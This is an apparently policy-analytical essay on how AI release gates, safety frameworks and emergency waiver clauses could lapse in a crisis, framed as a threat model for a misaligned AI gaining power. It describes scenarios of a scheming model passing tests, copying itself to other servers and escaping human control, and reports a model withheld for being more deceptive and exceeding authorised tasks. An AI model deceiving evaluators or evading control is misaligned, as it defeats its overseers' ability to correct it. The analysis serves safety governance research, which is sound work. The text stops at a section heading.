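SB 53 gives company promises some legal force. If a large developer breaks its own framework, the state's Attorney General can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation. But the company can rewrite the framework, and it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and its reasons. If its framework required two weeks of alignment testing, a company facing a crisis could shorten the requirement to two days, release the model with the usual report, and publish its justification weeks later. Regulators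 might question whether the new framework was adequate, but the company wouldn't need the governor to declare an emergency before making the change.

New York's legislature came closer to a prohibition in 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden developers to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on condition of amendments that removed the ban and made the law more like California's. Its duties begin on 1 January 2027, so they are not yet in force as of December 2026. *Trust but Verify* reports that SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois.

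The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Since August 2025, providers of such models have had to notify the European Commission, reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft, report serious incidents and test the models, including by attacking them. The Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, as the training company Enterprise DNA (2026) notes.

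The Commission can stop a model, but the provider does not need its approval before release. The Act works more like product safety law, in which the manufacturer does the testing and the authorities can order a recall. A recall is a poor remedy for a misaligned system that has already copied itself elsewhere. The Act also mostly excludes models that a company uses only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights.

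A voluntary code of practice fills part of that gap. Signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they themselves judge its systemic risks acceptable. They must report their reasoning to the Commission's AI Office.

China comes closest to having a general release gate. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service that could shape opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. In practice the regulator treats this as approval, and chatbots don't launch to the Chinese public without it. Companies that build a service on someone else's approved model complete a simpler registration with local officials.

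These rules can stop a release, and officials could suspend them in a crisis, but doing so would remove little protection against takeover. The accompanying technical standard focuses on political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, privacy and accuracy in a model's output. One test requires the model to refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it should not answer. A scheming model could pass by giving polite and politically careful answers. The rules also exempt research and internal use that doesn't involve a service to the public, so they would not have covered Agent-4 either.

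### Promises that companies make to themselves

For most frontier models, the only gate that asks about misalignment belongs to the developer. At OpenAI, the company's leadership has the last word.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. When a model reaches one, the company writes a safety case and a governance body inside Google must find it adequate before external release. The September 2025 version extended this to large-scale internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. If the takeover scenarios are realistic, these internal deployments are the right place for a gate, but Google's own managers still control it.

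Anthropic once promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. The version adopted in February 2026 relies more on published risk reports, which also cover some models in internal use, and commits the company to delay only in narrower circumstances. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the main decisions. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic also promised designated government partners expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. These partners can run their own tests before a broad release, but Anthropic did not promise them a veto.

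One case from 2026 suggests that voluntary release gates can work even when they cost a company money. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it after internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said that the model fell short of the company's standards for alignment, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. No law required OpenAI to hold the model back, but the company accepted the delay after its own tests found the kind of problem that matters in AI takeover scenarios.

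This case shows that a voluntary gate can hold under commercial pressure in an industry where a few weeks' lead matters, but not that one would hold in a war scare, when the pressure might come from a president. OpenAI also had an alternative it could release soon, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November. Shelving a public release does not by itself end internal use, as OpenBrain's treatment of Agent-2 illustrates.

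### What an emergency would have to suspend

The regimes in place in December 2026 compare as follows.

| Regime | Before release | Who can enforce it | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order and framework | Optional government access for up to 30 days | Nobody | Only if the developer agrees |
| US export controls | A licence, if Commerce demands one | Commerce Department | Yes, on an unsettled legal basis |
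| California's SB 53 | Published framework and model report | State Attorney General, through fines | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties from January 2027 | State Attorney General, through fines | No |
| EU AI Act | Testing and risk reduction by the provider | European Commission | It can restrict or withdraw a model, but does not approve it first |
| Chinese rules | Security assessment and filing for public services | Cyberspace Administration | Yes |
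| Company frameworks | The company's own tests and safeguards | The company's leadership | Yes, if the leadership chooses |

Only a few of these rows list a requirement that officials could formally suspend. Chinese officials could waive a security assessment, and the Commission could promise not to act against a model. Commerce could drop a licence requirement, as it did on 30 June, though the company had strengthened its safeguards first.

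In the remaining cases, a government can use an emergency to persuade a company to release a model early. A president might tell a chief executive that the country needs the new model within days. The chief executive can agree because the company wrote the rule, and at most the company has to amend a document and explain itself later. This requires no emergency clause in a statute and no court ruling on whether the crisis was real. Formally suspending a safety gate is therefore often unnecessary at present. On this point, the published scenarios are more realistic than the argument from emergency.

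This weakens premise 1 but gives no reason to worry less about takeover. A formal waiver usually names the person who granted it and can have an expiry date. When a company quietly shortens its own tests at a government's request, outsiders may not know, and no date is set for restoring the full tests. Premise 5, that the lapse lasts long enough to matter, may then be easier to satisfy than after an open suspension.

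## Emergency and waiver clauses already written into AI rules

Premise 2 of the argument from emergency is that someone has the power to waive a gate in a crisis. Several existing AI rules contain clauses that name this person. Most of these clauses cover particular uses of AI, and only those in company policies deal with the release of a frontier model.

### Europe's Article 46

The EU AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including some in policing, hiring and critical infrastructure. Before anyone sells or uses a system for one of these purposes, it must pass a conformity assessment, a check against requirements such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight.

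*Article 46*, as published by activeMind.legal, lets a national market surveillance authority permit the use of a specific system before its assessment is finished. The reason must be exceptional, such as public security, the protection of life or a threat to key infrastructure. The permission covers one country and lasts for a "limited period", with no maximum in days, while the provider completes the assessment.

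Police and civil protection authorities may start using a system without permission in an urgent public-security situation, or when someone's life or physical safety is in specific and imminent danger. They must request permission during the use or promptly afterwards. If permission is refused, they must stop immediately and discard everything the system produced.

Discarding the output works well for some systems, such as one that gives police a list of face matches. It doesn't undo changes an AI agent has made to a power grid's control software, or remove a copy the agent has made of itself on somebody else's server.

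Under Article 46, the authority may grant permission only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements. It must also inform the European Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object, and the Commission can have the permission withdrawn. Providers normally assess most of the listed high-risk systems themselves. A system permitted under Article 46 could therefore get more scrutiny from a public official than it would have without the emergency, although the official would be working in a hurry.

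Article 46 does not lift the separate duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, so a frontier developer can't use it to avoid testing its model. Armies don't need it, because the Act excludes military and national security uses. The clause has had little chance to be used, because the high-risk rules were originally due to start in August 2026. The Commission proposed the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) partly to delay those rules, and it became law that July.

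### Urgent military need

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets the American rules for autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the directive requires hardware and software testing for the weapons it covers. Some weapons also need a senior review, in which three top officials must approve the system before formal development and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of "urgent military need".

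The waiver removes the need for senior officials' approval but leaves the ordinary testing requirement in place. The argument from emergency depends on a broader exemption, but this one still matters because those officials are best placed to ask whether the tests were good enough.

The directive sets no time limit on a waiver. Congress has since required the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defence committees of a waiver within 30 days, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The notice must include the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon and how long the waiver should last. Part of the notice can be classified.

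Nobody outside the government knows whether the Pentagon has ever used this waiver. In 2019 a spokesperson said that the department had not yet required any weapon to go through the senior review. Either no weapon had met the criteria, or any that did had received a waiver (Breaking Defense, 2023). Officials later refused to say whether they had approved any autonomous systems (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) called the waiver a significant loophole.

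The 2023 text may already be out of date. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The same order told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and reversed several of the Biden administration's oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). This makes the update more likely to loosen the directive than to tighten it, unless Congress intervenes. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported that a Senate panel approved its own rules on autonomous weapons in the summer.

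The definition of a weapon may matter more than the waiver. CSIS argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, and that this would require a new definition. Until then, a frontier model that helps to choose targets but doesn't itself control a weapon might bypass the senior review without needing a waiver.

### Waivers in civilian agencies

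Civilian agencies follow the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a White House budget office memorandum better known as M-25-21. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must follow these practices, including testing before deployment, continued monitoring and human oversight, and had until April 2026 to document compliance.

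An agency's Chief AI Officer can waive any of these practices for a particular system, but only after finding in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The second ground doesn't require a crisis, so a long backlog of benefit claims might be enough if the agency considered the work critical and testing would delay it.

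The waiver has no fixed end date. The person who grants it works for the agency that wants the system and also has the job of promoting AI there. The main protection is publicity. Agencies must track their waivers, report them to the budget office and disclose them publicly, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. This lets journalists look for these waivers in a way they can't for the Pentagon's.

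M-25-21 replaced a Biden-era memorandum that also allowed waivers, so the waiver power has already remained through one change of government. PolicyRisk's *OMB Memo M-25-21* (2026) still treated the memorandum as current in May 2026. M-25-21 doesn't cover national security systems.

### From emergencies to competitors

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) contained the clause that best fits the argument from emergency. Anthropic promised to pause when its safeguards fell behind, with an exception for "a situation of extreme emergency". The example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, developing AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe if not stopped. If AI could help with the defence, Anthropic could imagine a "substantial loosening of these restrictions".

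Anthropic would loosen the rules only after consulting governments, and would explain its reasons publicly as far as possible. The clause was part of the process for updating the policy, which required the board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in governing the company. It set no end date and did not specify which tests would remain. *Responsible Scaling*, a review by the think tank IAPS, noted that the policy did not otherwise specify when Anthropic would alert governments to risks it had identified. Officials might therefore have first heard about a dangerous model when the company wanted to loosen the rules for it.

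The 2023 policy made much less allowance for ordinary competition. According to a footnote, the danger from other companies' language models did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous too.

By May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy no longer had an emergency clause, but a footnote let the company lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent protection. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then add only a little to an existing risk. In return, the company promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation.

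OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, with tighter conditions. OpenAI first had to confirm rigorously that another developer had gone ahead without comparable safeguards. It could then lower its own only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Without that last condition, which Anthropic's footnote lacked, two companies with such clauses could each keep lowering their safeguards in response to the other.

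The argument that one more unsafe model adds little risk is reasonable for some kinds of misuse. If a terrorist can already get instructions for a weapon from one chatbot, a second chatbot that gives them too may not make much difference. The argument is much weaker for misalignment, because each misaligned system adds its own chance of causing harm. Suppose each of two independent systems has a 5 per cent chance of escaping human control. The chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.95², or about 9.8 per cent, so the second system nearly doubles the risk.

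In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* around the problem of competition. The July 2026 version has no emergency clause. It separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

Anthropic's firmest remaining promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic promises to delay such a model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model too. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic promises to delay until its own are at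 least as good. Neither promise applies if a close competitor has poor safeguards. The company says it might still pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so.

The new policy also adds checks for cases where a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead despite high risk across the industry. The company must explain the comparison in its risk report, and both the board and the trust must approve the report. Since April, the trust has also been able to demand an external review of a risk report.

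Another provision could work as a quiet waiver. Anthropic promises either to maintain the safeguards it describes in a risk report or to track and report noteworthy departures from them, generally in the next report, three to six months later. It should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk, but the policy sets no such standard for temporary changes. In a war scare, the company could suspend a safeguard for several weeks and disclose the suspension months later.

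Anthropic's published list of revisions records no use of the emergency clause. The competitor footnote also seems to have gone unused. When the company dropped its promise to reduce risk to an acceptable level regardless of what others did, it wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful developers stop and careless ones continue, had "not yet arisen". It changed the rule in advance, through the normal amendment process.

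People disagree about how serious a retreat this was. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises that many people had based important decisions on. The essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by someone who helped develop such policies in 2023, replies that earlier versions had always warned that commitments might change if competitors didn't match them. That fairly describes the 2025 footnote, but the 2023 policy gave readers much less reason to expect such changes. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company wouldn't follow, but other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

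### Which clauses could carry a takeover plot

| Clause | Trigger | Who decides | Time limit | Duties that follow | Emergency needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 46, ordinary route | Exceptional reasons, such as public security | National authority | "Limited period" | Finish the assessment; inform the Commission | Yes |
| Article 46, urgent route | Urgent security need or imminent threat to life | Police or civil protection | Until the authority decides | Request permission; stop and discard outputs if refused | Yes |
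| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Urgent military need | Deputy Secretary of Defense | None | Notify Congress within 30 days | Yes |
| M-25-21 | A practice would raise risk or impede critical operations | Agency's Chief AI Officer | None | Report and publish the waiver | No |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Extreme emergency | Board, after consulting the trust and governments | None | Explain publicly where possible | Yes |
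| Anthropic, 2025 | A competitor lacks equivalent safeguards | Board, after consulting the trust | None | Acknowledge the risk; press for regulation | No |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A competitor lacks comparable safeguards | Company leadership | None | Announce the change; stay safer than the competitor | No |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Comparison with competitors is a major reason to proceed | Chief executive and safety officer, with board and trust approval | None | Publish the comparison | No |

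Premise 2 is true of all these rules, but a takeover plot also needs a waiver that covers the right system and lasts long enough. Article 46 is a poor candidate because it covers one system in one country and requires an authority to find that the system complies. The urgent route, which allows use before the authority replies, is riskier only if the system can do something irreversible in that time. M-25-21 could leave an untested system inside a civilian agency for years, but gaining power that way would be slow and public.

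The Pentagon's waiver could give a misaligned system control of weapons during a war scare, with few people outside the government aware of it. It would be more useful late in a plot, to a system the armed forces already trusted, than to a misaligned model still trying to get past its tests.

Governments can also pressure a company to drop its own restrictions without using any of these clauses. Arms Control Today reports that in February and March 2026 the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic after the company refused to remove contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Those terms did not concern testing, but officials could apply similar pressure to get a model early.

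A competitor clause is the best candidate because it applies to the frontier model itself and doesn't require an emergency. The industry is always competitive, so a company can rely on such a clause at any time. OpenBrain in *AI 2027* had a Chinese competitor close behind, so it could have adopted Anthropic's July 2026 policy without triggering either of the policy's firm promises to delay. The board and the trust would still have had to approve a decision that relied heavily on the competitor's progress, much as the Oversight Committee did.

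## Emergency powers and the claim that they never fully recede

In the United States, declaring a national emergency activates particular powers that Congress has written into other statutes, and every other law stays in force. If the law required a safety test for an AI model, a president who had declared an emergency would still need a statute that allowed the test to be waived. This limits premise 2 of the argument from emergency, that someone has the power to waive a gate, though less than it might seem.

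### How a declaration works

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976, after a Senate committee found some 470 emergency powers in federal law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2019). The Act ended the four emergencies still in effect, including one that Franklin Roosevelt had declared in 1933 over the banking crisis, according to Little. Since then, presidents have had to declare an emergency publicly and specify which powers they are activating. The emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* notes that neither the Act nor most related laws define an emergency.

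*The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) counts 137 available powers, while Michigan Public (2025) gives 150 for a list compiled by the Brennan Center, where Goitein works. The extra 13 are probably the 13 powers that need a declaration by Congress, which an older edition of the Brennan Center's guide counts separately. Nearly 100 of the powers have no meaningful condition except the emergency declaration itself, according to *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026).

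Emergency powers range from waiving rules on dumping garbage at sea to taking over communications facilities. The Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies* notes that some let a president suspend a particular law. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, for example, President Bush suspended a law on minimum wages for federal construction work, but only in the affected area. This is a good model of how an AI release gate would be openly suspended. Nothing similar exists for frontier models, because no federal statute requires companies to test them before release. The Constitution allows only one of its protections to be suspended, habeas corpus, which lets prisoners challenge their detention in court.

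By June 2026 presidents had declared 91 emergencies under the Act, and about 50 were still in force, according to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*. The oldest dates from November 1979, when Iranian students were holding American diplomats hostage in Tehran. President Trump renewed it in November 2026 for a 48th year, saying that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" (The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026)).

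The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency by a simple majority of both houses, without the president's signature. *Presidential emergency powers, explained* (Protect Democracy, 2024) recounts that the Supreme Court ruled such legislative vetoes unconstitutional in 1983. The president can now veto a resolution to end an emergency, and Congress needs two-thirds of each house to override the veto. In 2019 majorities of 248–181 in the House and 53–36 in the Senate opposed President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but the Cato Institute notes that they fell short of two-thirds. The Act also requires Congress to consider every six months whether each emergency should continue, which it has almost never done.

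### What the courts have stopped

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the government to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Truman had declared a national emergency more than a year earlier, but no statute authorised the seizure, and Congress had rejected such a power in 1947. The steel companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* 55 days after the seizure.

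Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion became the standard guide to presidential power. Under it, the president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will. As Goitein summarises the resulting rule, a president may disregard a statute only if Congress had no constitutional authority to pass it. If Congress required testing of frontier models, a president who waived the tests without statutory permission would almost certainly lose in court.

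Statutes that do grant emergency powers have limits too. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president restrict foreign transactions to deal with a threat largely from abroad. In 2025 President Trump used it to impose tariffs on almost every trading partner. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in February 2026 that the Act does not authorise tariffs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026). The government had relied on the word "regulate", but the Court noted that none of the eight verbs listed beside it, such as "investigate" and "prohibit", allows a president to raise revenue.

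Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress for executive actions of extraordinary importance. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case. A president who claimed that a vague statutory phrase gave the power to waive AI testing would probably face both objections.

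The tariff case also shows how long an unlawful measure can last. The lower courts ruled against the tariffs but left them in place during the appeals, so the government kept collecting them until the Supreme Court ruled, about a year after the first tariffs were imposed. Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* reports that the government collected more than $130 billion and that the administration imposed replacement tariffs under another law within hours of the ruling. A month later the President renewed the trade-deficit emergency behind most of the original tariffs. In *AI 2027*, only three months pass between the arrival of Agent-4 and the last month in which people plausibly had a chance of keeping control.

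Both cases reached the Supreme Court because businesses that were losing money sued. A company that gets a waiver for its own model has no reason to sue. A competitor might sue, but would probably rather have the same waiver. Members of the public who feared a misaligned system would struggle to show the concrete personal injury that federal courts require. An unlawful waiver of AI testing might therefore never come before a judge.

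### Can rules govern an emergency?

The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi party in 1933, argued in *Political Theology* (1922) that rules cannot control emergency power. Laws assume normal conditions, he wrote, so no law can specify in advance what will count as an extreme emergency or what ending it will require. Somebody has to decide, and Schmitt held that whoever decides is the real sovereign. If this is right, even a carefully written waiver clause would not restrain a determined leader. Schmitt was right that emergencies are hard to define, as the National Emergencies Act shows, but it doesn't follow that the person who declares one can do anything. Truman seized the steel mills because he decided that a strike would be an emergency, and he gave them back after losing in court.

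The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter accepted that democracies need to concentrate power in a severe crisis but thought that rules could keep the arrangement temporary. *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948) takes its name from the Roman practice of appointing a dictator for up to six months. Rossiter set 11 conditions, including that the people who will hold emergency powers should not decide when those powers begin or end. The National Emergencies Act lets the president decide both, by declaring an emergency and renewing it every year. An AI company that decides when a crisis justifies loosening its own safety rules also violates Rossiter's conditions.

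Oren Gross, a law professor, proposed in "Chaos and Rules" (2003) that officials who believe only an illegal act can prevent a disaster should break the law openly and then seek the public's approval. The legislature could protect them from punishment, or they could face prosecution or lose office. The law would stay intact, and the personal risk should discourage officials from acting on weak excuses.

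Lincoln did something similar in 1861, enlarging the army without the congressional approval the Constitution requires. He told Congress he had acted "whether strictly legal or not" and trusted it to approve, and it did, according to the Congressional Research Service. Under Gross's approach, a law on AI testing would have no emergency exception, and a president who ordered an untested release would have to defend it afterwards. This works badly if the mistake is irreversible, because punishing a president for releasing a misaligned system doesn't get the system back.

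Law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that courts and legislatures should defer to the executive in emergencies. They think governments must always trade liberty against security, and that a crisis changes the best balance. The executive has secret information and can act within hours, while judges are slower and know less. Posner and Vermeule accept that the executive makes mistakes but doubt that judges would make fewer.

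The argument for deferring to the executive is much weaker for safety testing than for, say, detaining suspected terrorists. Deference makes sense when the executive knows more than the people checking its decisions. A test of an AI model produces information that the president does not yet have, and the evaluators may understand the model better than anyone in the White House. Speed is still an advantage if the crisis is urgent, but a president who skips the test gives up some of the knowledge that was supposed to justify deference.

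### The ratchet and its critics

The economist Robert Higgs gave the ratchet its best-known form in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of the growth of American government. In a crisis the government takes on new authority, and afterwards it gives up some of that authority but not all. If A is the level of authority before the crisis, P is the peak and B is the level afterwards, the ratchet claims that

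A < B < P.

American government was already growing, so Higgs also claims that B is higher than authority would have been by then without the crisis. This second condition is harder to test because nobody can observe what would have happened. Higgs attributes the incomplete retreat to officials and businesses that benefit from the new powers, courts that approve them, and a public that gets used to them.

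Posner and Vermeule, in "Accommodating Emergencies" (2003) and *Terror in the Balance*, object that believers in a ratchet rarely explain why politics would move only one way. If voters and judges can accept new powers in a crisis, they can also reject them later. They add that the United States has had many emergencies since the 1790s, so if each had permanently reduced civil liberties, Americans would have very few left. A measure may also survive because people found it useful, in which case keeping it isn't a failure.

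The objection about civil liberties is good, but it doesn't refute Higgs, because he was writing mainly about the government's authority over the economy. The National Emergencies Act also provides the kind of mechanism Posner and Vermeule ask for, since the president alone can declare or renew an emergency, while Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to end one against the president's wishes. The proposed ARTICLE ONE Act would reverse this by ending an emergency after 30 days unless both houses voted to continue it, and the law professor Bruce Ackerman would require a larger majority for each extension. A House committee approved the ARTICLE ONE Act unanimously in 2024, but the full House never voted on it, according to The Preamble.

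The historical record is mixed. These cases come mostly from the lists kept by the Brennan Center and the Congressional Research Service.

| Emergency measure | Began | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping emergency in the First World War | February 1917 | Congress ended it in March 1921 |
| Banking emergency | 1933 | Congress ended it through the 1976 Act |
| Law allowing wage and price controls | 1970 | It expired in 1974 |
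| Iran emergency | November 1979 | Still in force |
| Emergency after the September 11 attacks | September 2001 | President Trump renewed it in August 2025 |
| Wage-law suspension after Katrina | September 2005 | President Bush ended it eight weeks later |
| Border emergency | February 2019 | President Biden ended it in 2021 and President Trump reinstated it in 2025 |
| COVID-19 emergency | March 2020 | Congress ended it in April 2023 |

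The claim that emergency powers never fully recede is clearly too strong. About 40 of the 91 emergencies declared under the Act have ended, and the wage-law suspension ended completely within two months. But the Council on Foreign Relations finds that the number of ongoing economic emergencies has climbed steadily since the mid-1980s. Most of these are the legal basis for foreign sanctions, which presidents use routinely in foreign policy, so the total overstates how much crisis power remains over Americans. In these few cases, powers seem to last longest when renewing them takes only a signature and few voters notice the burden.

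Emergency powers may also ratchet up through precedent, as each president copies and extends what the last one did. Goitein describes the 2019 border emergency as the first declared under the Act expressly to get around Congress in a policy dispute. President Biden then tried to use emergency powers to cancel student debt, and President Trump declared nine emergencies in the first eight months of his second term, compared with Biden's 11 in four years. *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers* (2026), from the campaign group Americans for Prosperity Foundation, predicts that the next president will almost certainly expand these powers again. Presidents have become more willing to claim emergency powers, but they do not always gain them, since the Supreme Court blocked both the debt plan and the tariffs.

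### Who could set aside an AI safety check

A president can change the checks that the executive branch created, even without an emergency. These include the voluntary review under the June 2026 order, the budget office's rules for civilian agencies and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The duty to tell Congress about a waiver of that directive would remain, because it comes from a statute.

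If Congress created a binding gate, the wording of any exception would matter a great deal. Diamond gives an example from the Defense Production Act, the law that the President uses to move computing power in the AI Futures Project's sequel. The act lets a president drop several limits on government investment in industry on the sole condition that a national emergency exists, so a court may have nothing else to check. An AI law that required testing "except in a national emergency" would have the same defect. The president could meet the condition unilaterally, and any of the 50 or so existing emergencies might arguably satisfy it.

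A national emergency declaration would not suspend state laws such as California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, but Congress could override them and governors could suspend them. California's governor can suspend a regulatory statute in a declared emergency if strict compliance would hinder the response. New York's governor can suspend statutes during a disaster for renewable periods of up to 30 days. A company in a hurry would rarely need a suspension, though, because it can amend its own safety framework.

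A president might also claim a power that doesn't exist. In 2025 President Trump said he would declare a national emergency to keep control of Washington's police past a 30-day legal limit, although Goitein says none of the 137 emergency powers covers the police. A company that received an equally baseless order to release a model could challenge it, but might prefer to comply and blame the government if anything went wrong.

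A president can pressure a company without using any legal power. The president could ask it to speed up a release as easily as the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and courts would have little to review if the company agreed. Premise 2 is therefore strong as a claim about what a president could achieve in practice, even though it is weak as a claim about formal waivers of frontier-model tests, because there is so little to waive.

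### More control or less testing?

For AI, Higgs's ratchet most directly predicts more executive control. Compulsory testing is a form of government authority, so if officials introduced it in a crisis, the ratchet predicts that some of it would remain afterward.

Export controls are an example of emergency authority becoming permanent. Presidents declared emergencies in 1983, 1984, 1990, 1994 and 2001 to keep these controls in force when the underlying law lapsed, and Congress made the authority permanent in 2018. The Commerce Department probably used that authority for the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to take its frontier model Fable 5 offline.

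But oversight can disappear while the emergency behind it continues. President Biden's 2023 order on AI amended a 2015 emergency over malicious hacking, partly to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained powerful models. President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025, which ended the plan to use the emergency's powers for AI oversight, but he renewed the hacking emergency in March 2026.

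A crisis could therefore increase government control and weaken testing at the same time if it left the president free to decide, model by model, which systems needed tests. Under the ratchet effect, the president would keep that discretion after the crisis, and the amount of testing would depend on who held the office. The American arrangement of 2026 already came close to this.

Premise 5, that a waiver lasts long enough for a misaligned system to gain access and authority, doesn't require the legal change to be permanent. When President Bush ended the wage-law suspension after eight weeks, the old rule applied again to new contracts. If a president ended a testing waiver after eight weeks, the next model would need a test, but the untested one might already be running on military networks, with staff and software depending on it.

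## The US Mark 14 torpedo

According to *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017), American submarines entered the Second World War with a torpedo whose production version the Navy had never fired at a real target. The Mark 14 ran too deep, exploded too early or did not explode at all. The Navy needed 21 months of war to fix it, according to *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (Matthews, 2011). The case bears on three premises of the argument from emergency: that people in a crisis waive a gate instead of tightening it (premise 3), that the missing test would have exposed the danger (premise 4), and that the lapse lasts long enough to matter (premise 5). It supports premises 4 and 5 much better than premise 3.

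### How the weapon worked

The Mark 14 could travel 4,500 yards at 46 knots, and a mechanism that sensed water pressure kept it at a chosen depth. Its most ambitious part was the Mark 6 exploder, which the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance began developing in 1922. Warships had armour on their sides but not underneath, so the Bureau wanted the torpedo to explode under the keel. A steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field. As the torpedo approached the hull, the changing field produced a voltage in a coil, which set off a circuit that released the firing pin. If the torpedo struck the ship's side instead, the impact released the same pin.

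In May 1926 a torpedo with the new exploder sank an old submarine. According to *Torpedoes*, a chapter in the Bureau's official history, the first shot succeeded and the Navy made no other destructive test of a magnetic exploder before the war. The Submarine Review's *A New Perspective* reports two live shots that year, one of which passed under the target without exploding.

Even two successes would have shown very little. Submarine captains later estimated that one torpedo in ten exploded early. At that rate, testers would have needed 22 shots for a 90 per cent chance of seeing at least one early explosion.

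Money was one reason for the lack of testing. A torpedo cost about $10,000, roughly as much as a fighter aircraft without its engine, according to the Naval Submarine League. The Navy therefore fitted test torpedoes with buoyant exercise heads so it could recover them, and set practice shots to run under the target to avoid damage.

Secrecy was the other reason. The Bureau feared that foreign navies would redesign their hulls if they learned of the magnetic exploder, so it gave the fleet a dummy version without the magnetic part until the summer of 1941. Britain, Germany and Italy developed their own magnetic exploders anyway. The secrecy mainly kept the device from American crews, who could have tested it many times by firing practice shots under targets.

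The Bureau had warnings before the war. In 1938 half the torpedoes in a destroyer exercise off California failed, and many came up from 90 feet of water with mud on their heads. The Bureau's investigator blamed poor maintenance or rough handling. A year later a visiting physicist found four causes of early explosions and reported that the engineers were not testing the exploder properly. The Bureau ordered corrections, but they were inadequate.

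### Three faults, each hiding the next

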